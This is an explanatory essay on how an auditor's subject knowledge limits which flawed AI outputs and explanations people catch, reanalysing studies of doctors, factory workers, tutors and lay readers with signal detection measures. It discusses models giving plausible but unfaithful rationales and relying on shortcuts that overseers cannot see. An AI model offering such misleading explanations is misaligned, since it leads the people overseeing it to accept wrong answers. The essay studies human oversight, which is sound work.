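# How an Auditor's Domain Knowledge Limits Which Faulty Model Reasoning Can Be Caught

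## What catching a flaw from an explanation means and how it is measured

People who supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) model often check it by reading the explanation that comes with its answer. Which flaws they can catch this way depends partly on what they know about the subject. Many of the more informative experiments come from medicine, because radiologists, family doctors and lay people can all look at the same sort of image, and researchers know which diagnosis is right.

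*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that labelled a photograph of a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The mole was a dysplastic nevus, which looks irregular but is benign. The model's fluent explanation cited the mole's symmetry, colour and border, and included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is one of the signs doctors look for in melanoma, so the explanation sounds plausible. A dermatologist may know that some harmless moles are also asymmetric, but someone who has only read a leaflet about skin cancer probably does not, and so has little reason to doubt the explanation.

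The auditor is the person who judges whether an answer and the reasons for it are sound. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), auditors are usually either domain experts or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Most of the experiments concern domain knowledge, and there the distinction that matters is narrower than expert versus layman. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors from internal and emergency medicine on the same chest X-rays. The radiologists are task experts because they are trained in the exact task. The other doctors are task non-experts, although they are physicians with years of practice. Expertise in this sense depends on both the person and the task, so the same radiologist would be a task non-expert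 when assessing a mole.

An explanation is anything given with an answer to justify it. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. A marked region is an outline or other annotation around the place where the finding is supposed to be. Some systems retrieve similar cases, which are earlier images with the same label the model has just given. A rationale is an explanation in words, like the one about the mole. These formats leave different amounts of work to the auditor. A heat map gives a location, and the auditor has to work out what is there and why it matters for the diagnosis, whereas a rationale states both the finding and the inference.

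### Flaws in the answer, the route and the explanation

The mole output had a wrong answer with a plausible explanation, which is the flaw most people have in mind when they talk about catching a model's mistakes. A model may also reach a right answer through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested one such feature, blue or purple skin markings, by adding them artificially to pictures of skin. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer.

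One output can have several of these flaws at once. In the mole study, an image classifier produced the label, and a separate vision-language model, GPT-4V, then wrote a rationale to fit it. Nothing in that procedure ensures that the mole's symmetry played any part in the classifier's choice of label. A dermatologist could catch the wrong diagnosis, but it is much less clear what they could do about the possible unfaithfulness, since the relevant facts are inside the classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that users receive explanations whose faithfulness they cannot verify.

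In most experiments, "catching a flaw" means rejecting a wrong answer while an explanation is on the screen. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell right advice from wrong, and they treat a right answer with a wrong explanation as an extension of the usual measures. Baer and colleagues found only three earlier experiments that directly manipulated whether the explanation was correct. Even these used explanations that clashed with the picture or puzzle in front of the participant, which a person can notice without knowing anything about the model. Such experiments are rare partly because researchers can score a wrong diagnosis against a known label, but to score unfaithfulness they need to know what drove the model. Baer and colleagues simulated both their data and their classifier so that they would know this.

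### Catch rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that an auditor rejects. It is nearly useless on its own, because an auditor who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. That auditor would also have a false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs rejected, of 100%, so measuring both rates reveals the problem.

Wixted (2026) makes the same point with a memory test in *Signal Detection Theory*. Someone who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says they recognize every one gets a perfect score but may remember none of them. The test has to include new faces to separate memory from a habit of saying yes. A test of auditors likewise needs both sound and faulty cases. Gaube and colleagues gave their doctors only correct advice, so their experiment can measure how much a marked region helps but not the catch rate.

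Signal detection theory, the framework that Wixted describes, combines the two rates. It assumes that every output leaves the auditor with some degree of suspicion. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the impressions are noisy and the two groups overlap. The auditor sets a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of standard deviation:

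d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An auditor who rejects flawed and sound outputs equally often has a d' of zero. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also adopts it and stresses that the overseer must first detect the cues that point to a problem, which poor attention, motivation or training can hinder.

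Take two invented readers.

| | Rejects flawed outputs | Rejects sound outputs | d' | Correct decisions if half the outputs are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.10 | 70% |
| Reader B | 50% | 10% | 0 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.28 | 70% |

Reader A catches more flaws, but Reader B is better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. B misses more only because B requires stronger grounds before rejecting an output. If B relaxed that standard until B's false alarm rate reached A's 40%, the model predicts that B would catch about 85% of the flaws, compared with A's 80%. Accuracy does not distinguish the readers when half the outputs are flawed, since both are right 70% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. If only two in twelve are flawed, A is right 63% of the time and B 83%, even though neither reader has changed how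 they judge.

B is not necessarily the better person for the job. If a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, A's readiness to object may be justified. But a threshold is comparatively easy to move, and Wixted lists instructions and incentives among the things that shift it. To raise d', the auditor has to perceive a difference they previously could not, and knowledge of the subject probably matters there.

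There is some evidence that sensitivity and threshold respond to different things. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a stated theme was present in a set of 16 words, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Direct recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before they said a theme was present, but had no significant effect on d'. People with more task knowledge had a higher d', but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the shift. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from a null result among members of the public doing word puzzles, and d' here measured how well people detected themes, not the AI's errors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who detects more will also keep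 a steadier threshold.

A high catch rate can coexist with very poor discrimination in real data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer to deepfakes, with over 41,000 human decisions. Where a person's first answer conflicted with the AI's, the person resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, which is exactly reader A's catch rate. They also resisted right advice 66% of the time. Put into the formula, those two rates give a d' of only about 0.43. These people mostly stuck to what they already thought. (Berger and colleagues label things the other way round, with a "hit" for accepting right advice. The d' comes out the same, because turning both rates into acceptances reverses the sign of both z values and also swaps their places.)

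In its simple form, the measure assumes that suspicion varies as much across flawed outputs as across sound ones, which Wixted notes is often untrue. It also needs enough flawed items. Each lay reader in the mole study saw ten right labels and two wrong ones, so an individual's catch rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the formula breaks down at 0% and 100%. The usual correction replaces a catch rate of 100% with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of flawed items, so a reader who caught both wrong labels gets a corrected rate of 75%. An experiment of that size can provide some information about a group but very little about any one person in it.

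### What the auditor would have answered alone

Many experiments show people the model's answer and ask for a final diagnosis, rather than asking them to accept or reject the output, and then count a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as a failure to catch the error. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, point out that the person may have found the same wrong answer convincing without any help. The lay readers in the mole study were right only 69.7% of the time before they saw any advice. Because the only possible answers were melanoma and harmless mole, anyone who would have erred alone on an image that the model also got wrong would have given the same answer as the model.

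An unaided baseline deals with this. The commonest version asks each person for a first answer, then shows the advice, then asks again, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. Four things can happen when the advice is wrong:

| First answer | Final answer | Reading from the final answer alone | Reading with the first answer known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Followed the advice | Followed the advice |
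| Right | Right | Resisted | Resisted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Followed the advice | Cannot tell |
| Wrong | Right | Resisted | Usually left unscored |

The third row is the important one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the rule behind it, which is that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer agrees with the advice. Researchers who use this scoring therefore report the share of initially right answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

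That is a cleaner measure of deference, the habit of following the model whether or not it is right, but it discards much of what expertise does. Suppose a task expert would get 90% of the cases right alone and a non-expert 50%, and each keeps 80% of those right answers when given wrong advice. Both score the same on this measure, but the expert keeps the right answer in 72% of all cases and the non-expert in only 40%. A study of how knowledge limits an audit should report both the share of right answers kept and the share of all cases in which the person keeps a right answer.

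Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour. People who have just written down an answer could be less willing to take advice than people who see the picture and the advice together, as they would with many real tools. A separate control group that works without AI avoids this problem, but it shows only the average effect and not who changed their mind. Neither design isolates the effect of the explanation unless some readers also see the model's answer without an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis plus a rationale and marked regions. Comparing the last two phases tests the effect of the explanation, although practice could account for some of any gain when the phases always run in the same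 order.

A baseline can also be too low for a drop in accuracy to reveal much harm. Xu and colleagues asked primary care doctors to name a skin disease from a photograph in free text. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and a comparison with medical students gives them some support. But accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 percentage points. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions and, at the average success rate, would have answered only roughly 0.3 of those cases correctly without AI. Accuracy also doesn't change when a doctor follows bad advice by replacing one wrong disease with the model's wrong disease. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often people switch to the model's specific wrong answer.

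Baselines also matter for odds ratios, which many of the medical studies report. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a result, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so readers need the starting point to work out how far the percentage moves. In the analysis by Gaube and colleagues, a task non-expert who received unmarked advice credited to a human had odds of 5.86 of a right diagnosis, a probability of 0.85. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 2.30 for marked regions gives about 13.5, a probability of about 0.93.

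## How knowledge of the subject exposes a bad explanation

When a dermatologist rejects the melanoma label because of the rationale about the mole, four things have happened. The flaw was visible in the explanation, which treated asymmetry as a sign of cancer. The dermatologist knew that some harmless moles are asymmetric too, which undermines that reasoning. They compared the explanation with what they knew, which someone near the end of a long list might not have done. Then they acted on the mismatch instead of assuming that the model had detected something they had missed.

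The steps can be written as a product:

P(catch) = s × k × c × a

Here s is the probability that the flaw shows in the explanation, and k is the probability that the auditor then knows the fact the flaw violates. Next, c is the probability that an auditor who knows the fact compares the explanation with it, and a is the probability that an auditor who has noticed the mismatch rejects the output. Each term is conditional on those before it, so the equation holds for any auditor by the chain rule of probability. It is not fitted to data, and none of the experiments below measures all four terms.

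With invented values of 0.8 for s, 0.5 for k, 0.7 for checking and 0.9 for action, the auditor catches 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%, of the flawed outputs. If training raises k to 0.9, the catch rate rises to about 45%. Even with perfect knowledge, checking and action, the auditor would catch at most 80%, because a fifth of the flaws never show in the explanation, as can happen with shortcuts. The value of knowledge also depends on the other terms. If s were only 0.2, the same training would raise the catch rate from about 6% to 11%.

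In practice it's hard to change k without changing the other factors. People who know a subject may check more often because checking is easy for them, or less often because they feel sure of themselves. The product also leaves out errors caught without using the explanation, such as when a dermatologist recognises the mole at a glance and never reads the rationale. It also doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

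### Testing a view and forming one

An expert looking at a picture of a mole usually has some idea of what it is before reading the model's explanation. The expert can test the explanation against that idea and treat a mismatch as a reason for suspicion. Someone with no idea reads the same explanation to form one. They can still notice that it contradicts itself or the picture, but they have no independent opinion to compare it with. This is one argument for asking auditors to answer before they see the AI's output.

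Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 participants an image classifier's labels for handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were familiar, and others came from Kannada, an Indian script. Although the type of explanation was the same, the familiar and unfamiliar digits produced markedly different results in how long people took and in how correct and helpful they found the explanations for right and wrong labels.

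People who can't assess an explanation may also give it credit for the parts they don't understand. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found that jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying. Lay readers assumed that the jargon filled gaps in an otherwise incomplete explanation. This habit is especially bad for an auditor, who should be objecting to those gaps.

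Baer and colleagues designed a task in which participants could not test the explanation against prior knowledge. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each overlaid with a heat map, and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to each curve. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid that stretch, so participants needed the heat map to find it. For one group, the heat map marked the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then predicted the classes of 20 more without feedback.

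| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who named the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Most of the drop in performance had therefore occurred by the time the heat map was only 70% correct. The participants didn't seem to realise how badly they were doing, even after 20 rounds of feedback that could have shown them the heat map wasn't much use. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations.

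Even among the 51 people who had accurate heat maps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The experiment had no group with relevant knowledge, and it asked people to predict the AI rather than to judge it, so we can't tell from it how much an expert would have gained. It does show fairly clearly how readers perform when they have only the explanation.

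### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have long run experiments in which people of different expertise read the same bad explanations. The experiments don't involve AI, but the task is close to auditing a rationale. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) began this line of research. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises its method and results. Weisberg and colleagues described psychological findings to 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Each finding came with an explanation, which people rated from −3 to +3.

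One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some readers also got a remark that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which doesn't help explain it.

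Novices, students and experts all rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. A class in the subject was apparently not enough to protect the students, though there were only 22 of them.

Noticing the circularity takes no knowledge of the brain, but the experts also knew that naming a brain region did nothing to repair the explanation. Of the four steps, the neuroscience probably interfered with checking, for readers who could otherwise have seen the problem. The experts also rated good explanations lower when they contained the extra neuroscience. That may be a reasonable reaction to padding, but an auditor who rejects outputs because of padding will also reject some sound ones.

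Weisberg and colleagues tested the three groups in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than it looks. An otherwise admiring commentator warned readers in Discover Magazine's *Critiquing a Classic* that results are appealing when they confirm what people already believe.

The basic effect has held up reasonably well. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) studied it in four experiments with 385 students in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. According to Väth and colleagues, several studies have shown that length alone doesn't account for the effect. Length could be a confound because adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer, and Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that their 322 participants preferred longer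 explanations. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people, which found a mild but highly significant effect among lay readers. Other features of explanations mislead people in the same way. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations with more causes in them, and ones that attach an empty label to the phenomenon.

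Whether expertise protects people is less settled. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online version with 430 people, from those who hadn't finished high school to professors of neuroscience. Including neuroscience in an explanation raised its ratings mostly among the less expert, as before. But experts were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some of them gave two or three points to mere restatements. Expertise seems to have made people less impressed by neuroscience in good and bad explanations alike. That looks more like a change in how they judged one kind of content than a better ability to tell good explanations from bad.

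This null result should not carry too much weight. Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants, only 84 of the people they recruited were at the two highest levels of expertise, and ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. They also cite an experiment by Hopkins and colleagues (2019) in which experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than between the 0.89 and 0.20 in their own sample.

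The British Psychological Society (BPS) reported an experiment with the opposite result. Adding irrelevant neuroscience and a brain scan to articles about education made them more credible, and the effect was larger among people who already knew more about neuroscience. These people may have been more like Weisberg's students than her experts, knowing enough to recognise the terms but not enough to see that they were irrelevant.

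### Birds, and what non-experts do with a wrong explanation

Participants in those experiments did not have to accept or reject an answer. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. They varied the correctness of the answers and explanations separately. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and three of the explanations in each group were correct.

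An explanation counted as correct here if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had misidentified the bird in the photograph. Some people got a short description, which counted as incorrect if it misdescribed the named species, for example by giving a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. Others got three similar pictures, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed other species.

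A short test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Experts were more likely to keep a right first answer when the AI contradicted it, with either kind of explanation. This result is expected, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of participants suggests. On their own, non-experts named only 6% of the birds correctly in the group with descriptions and 8% in the group with pictures. (These figures are the final scores minus the reported gains, which must be in percentage points because they otherwise don't correspond to whole numbers of birds.) That makes 46 right first answers from non-experts in the whole experiment. If the AI was wrong about roughly half of those birds, the non-expert result rests on about two dozen cases.

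The more basic difference is that non-experts rarely had a right answer of their own to defend. With the AI's help they scored 46% and 43%, slightly below the 50% they would have scored by copying its answer every time. Experts improved from 48% and 46% alone to 57% and 55% with the AI's help, which is better than either the experts or the AI did separately.

Whether the explanation was correct affected non-experts more than experts. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, a correct explanation did more to persuade non-experts than experts. In their summary of this experiment, Baer and colleagues write that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, "particularly for non-experts".

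Non-experts may have noticed the bad explanations without being able to tell whether the answers were wrong too. In one example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the three "similar" pictures showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. Anyone can see that these birds look different from the one in the photograph. An expert can ignore them because the name fits the bird. A non-expert can't tell whether the answer is wrong or only the pictures are, and may well reject a correct answer.

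With similar pictures, the correctness of the explanation also affected how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice. This result is hard to use because Morrison and colleagues report a negative coefficient, which would mean that correct explanations made people give up right answers more often, but their text describes the opposite.

### A factory and an X-ray

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In it, 48 Siemens workers, who averaged almost 14 years of experience, checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. An AI gave each board a quality score. About half the workers saw only the score, and the rest also saw a heat map showing where the defect was supposed to be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for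 lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

Senoner and colleagues report how often people overruled wrong predictions and followed right ones, which is enough to work out d'. The values below are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Overruled wrong predictions | Overruled right predictions | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
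| Factory workers, score and heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 |

In the factory, the heat map improved both rates. Workers with the heat map found 93% of the defective boards, compared with 82% for those without it, and 73.1% of the workers who had it did better than the AI alone. Both groups spent about five seconds on each board. A heat map that points to one component probably makes the comparison much easier, and so raises c.

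With heat maps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%. The improvement came from following right predictions more often. They overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones, and d' barely moved, so they had mostly become more willing to go along with the AI. The factory results support Senoner and colleagues' general conclusion that explanations made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but the X-ray results do not.

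I would not read much into the exact catch rates in either experiment. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, and neither experiment had an unaided baseline.

The results were probably so much better in the factory because each worker had a picture of a faultless board to compare with. When the heat map marks a spot, the worker can look at the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. No reference picture exists for a particular patient's lungs, so a radiologist who looks at the marked area still has the hard task of deciding whether the shadow there is a lesion. Expertise is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the radiologists were experts too, with an average of 13.5 years in the job.

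Senoner and colleagues found further support for this when they repeated the factory task with people from an online work platform who had no experience with circuit boards. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and their detection of defects by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. The newcomers should have gained much less if the benefit depended mainly on years of factory experience, so most of the knowledge relevant to this task was apparently available on the screen.

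### Experts who reject good advice

Knowledge can also make people reject advice they should have taken. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 doctors who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors did this with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas with a heat map. In 16% of all decisions, the doctors' final diagnosis was wrong although the AI's was right.

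Roser and colleagues suggest that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI, but their counts only partly support this. When the AI was right, experts and the other doctors both went against it 19% of the time (46 of 240 decisions and 119 of 640). The significant difference was in how they changed their diagnoses. After correct advice, 5 of the experts' 21 changes went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, compared with 6 of 76 among the other doctors. This is strange for experts and perhaps worth following up, but it amounts to five decisions by at most four people, since only four of the doctors counted as experts.

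The experts also did no better than the non-experts when the AI was wrong. They kept 13 of 18 correct first answers (72%), and the non-experts kept 37 of 52 (71%). This may be partly because the two groups did not differ much in experience. The experts had treated an average of 33 cases in their careers and the non-experts 19.

Doctors disregarded good advice in 165 cases, and in 154 of these they had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. When Roser and colleagues interviewed the doctors afterwards, many could not give a specific reason and said that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right". Such a feeling can reflect real knowledge that is hard to put into words or just attachment to one's first answer, and the person who has it probably can't tell which. In terms of the four steps, these doctors disregarded the advice without being able to name a fact that it violated.

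Tutors were similarly ready to object. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which mostly means praising effort rather than ability. Everyone first completed a short training module. GPT-4 then supplied labels, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time, and in some conditions it also supplied written reasons or highlighting.

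The tutors scored 71.2% overall and the panel 74.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a tension between expertise and performance, in which novices do better by following a mostly accurate AI and experts do worse by overriding it. The d' formula gives a slightly different result. In the table below, the rows for this experiment average the four conditions with AI, and those for the oesophagus study are calculated from the counts of decisions.

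| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrett's oesophagus, experts | 33% | 19% | 0.4 |
| Barrett's oesophagus, other doctors | 37% | 19% | 0.6 |
| Praise, tutors | 30% | 18% | 0.4 |
| Praise, online panel | 20% | 11% | 0.4 |

Tutors rejected more wrong labels than the panel did, but also more right ones. They were about equally good at telling the two apart, and simply had a lower threshold for objecting. That lower threshold does more harm than good when the AI is right 80% of the time, because there are four right labels for every wrong one. It would be the better choice with a much less accurate AI.

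This experiment probably reveals little about the effect of knowledge. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the panel 71.4%, a difference that was not significant. Despite their profession, the tutors seem to have known no more about this task than people who had just read the guidelines. They may have had more confidence in their own judgement, which would produce roughly this pattern even without extra knowledge.

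Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept a wrong label, especially the tutors, who had been more sceptical. When the AI gave only a label, tutors got 66.0% of the wrongly labelled items wrong, compared with 75.5% for the panel. When GPT-4 also gave its reasons in words, the figures rose to 75.0% and 79.7%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise had no such effect. People would have made many of these mistakes without the AI, since those who worked without it got just over half of the same kind of items wrong.

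## Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Radiologists are a fairer test of expertise than the tutors were, because they have years of training in reading images and other doctors who read the same images have much less. Several teams have deliberately given radiologists wrong advice, and some have also given it to doctors or students who know less.

### Marking advice down and accepting it anyway

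Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight cases, each with a chest X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random for each doctor. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

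Every diagnosis came with a short list of findings. In the wrong cases, the researchers wrote plausible findings that would support the wrong diagnosis if the doctor believed them. The doctors saw this brief rationale, but no language model wrote it, and nothing on the X-ray marked where the findings were. They could enlarge the image and adjust its contrast in a separate viewer. They then rated the advice from 1 to 7 and either accepted the diagnosis or replaced it with their own.

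Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at noticing wrong advice. They rated it 1.00 point lower than right advice, while the others rated it only 0.40 points lower. Yet wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the others. Judging by these figures, expertise helps people see that advice is poor but does almost nothing to stop them from following it.

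That conclusion is too harsh on the radiologists. The scoring counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct and any rejection of right advice as an error, so the accuracy figures give catch rates and false alarm rates. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither. The rest of each group rejected exactly one, which gives the average catch rates below. The false alarm rates follow from the falls in accuracy.

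| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Fall in accuracy | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 50.4% | 9.5% | 40.1 points | 1.3 |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 37.8% | 24.7% | 37.5 points | 0.4 |

Radiologists did better on both counts. The falls in accuracy don't show this, because each is 100 minus the sum of the two rejection rates. A doctor who tossed a coin over every piece of advice would reject half of each kind and show no fall, and neither would a perfect doctor, who would reject all of the wrong advice and none of the right advice. The falls were similar mostly because both groups leaned towards accepting advice to a similar degree. Radiologists were far better at telling wrong advice from right, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

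Nobody read the X-rays unaided, so some of those acceptances may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, and chance would produce much the same spread between those who rejected both and those who rejected neither, whom Gaube and colleagues call "susceptible". If each radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece, 25% would reject both and 25% neither. If the other physicians each had a 38% chance, 14% would reject both and 39% neither. The observed shares of doctors who rejected both or neither are only slightly more extreme. This may be why none of the traits that the researchers measured, including years of practice, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

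The average ratings also don't prove that the same people noticed the problem and then accepted the advice anyway. If radiologists gave ratings two points lower in the half of their decisions that rejected wrong advice, and didn't change their ratings in the other half, the average would drop by one point without anyone knowingly accepting bad advice.

The labels are better evidence that radiologists' stated opinion of the advice differed from what they did with it, because the labels were assigned at random. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy.

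*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* demonstrates this more directly, with a simulation in which trainees read breast images alongside an AI's risk estimate. They chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, and separately recommended what to do next. When the AI was wrong and the trainee had picked the right category, 19.4% still changed the recommendation to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees who chose the right category but followed the AI's wrong advice had the knowledge they needed and had applied it to the image, but they failed at the last of the four steps from flaw to rejection.

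The individual X-rays suggest how knowledge helps doctors catch wrong advice. In two of the cases where doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, the problem was in a place where radiologists are known to miss things. One was a hernia behind the heart, and the other was a small collapse at the top of the lung. A doctor who knows about these blind spots has a reason to check them even when the advice points elsewhere. On a third X-ray, overlapping ribs could be mistaken for a nodule, but the correct diagnosis was a broken rib. Gaube and colleagues think the magnifying and contrast tools should have revealed the right answer in all three cases. If so, the doctors who missed these problems may have been able to recognise them but had nothing prompting them to check.

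### Arrows, boxes and typical cases

In their 2023 follow-up, Gaube and colleagues used the same X-rays but gave only correct advice, with or without arrows pointing at the finding. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians and by a non-significant 3.4 points among radiologists. Because none of the advice was wrong, we can't tell whether the arrows helped physicians see the finding or just made the advice more convincing.

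The radiologists' dislike of the AI had disappeared in the follow-up, which offers a clue to its cause. Doctors in 2021 rated correct AI advice without arrows 4.96 on average, and doctors in 2023 rated the same kind of advice 5.28. Ratings of advice presented as a human's hardly differed (5.28 and 5.26). Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. If so, the doctors in 2021 noticed enough errors to think less of the AI in general, but still accepted many of the errors it made.

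A further experiment, published in 2024, used the same eight cases but reintroduced wrong advice. Each of the 220 American physicians, 132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, received six right suggestions and two wrong ones. Half of the design compared two types of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a prototype, a typical X-ray of the disease that the AI had named, next to the patient's own.

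| | Correct diagnosis after right advice | Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | Seconds spent on right / wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 / 19.6 |
| Prototype | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 / 23.5 |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the two formats was not significant, but there were too few such cases to rule out a modest effect. The percentages after wrong advice look much worse than those from 2021, but the scoring was stricter because physicians now had to supply the correct diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one.

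Perhaps more worrying, physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. If errors often made them stop and look again, we would expect wrong advice to take longer.

The researchers measured what they called "simple trust". Roughly, it is how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Complete agreement after ten seconds scores twice as high as complete agreement after twenty, and quick disagreement scores below zero. Boxes raised simple trust by almost the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could make physicians follow wrong advice more often.

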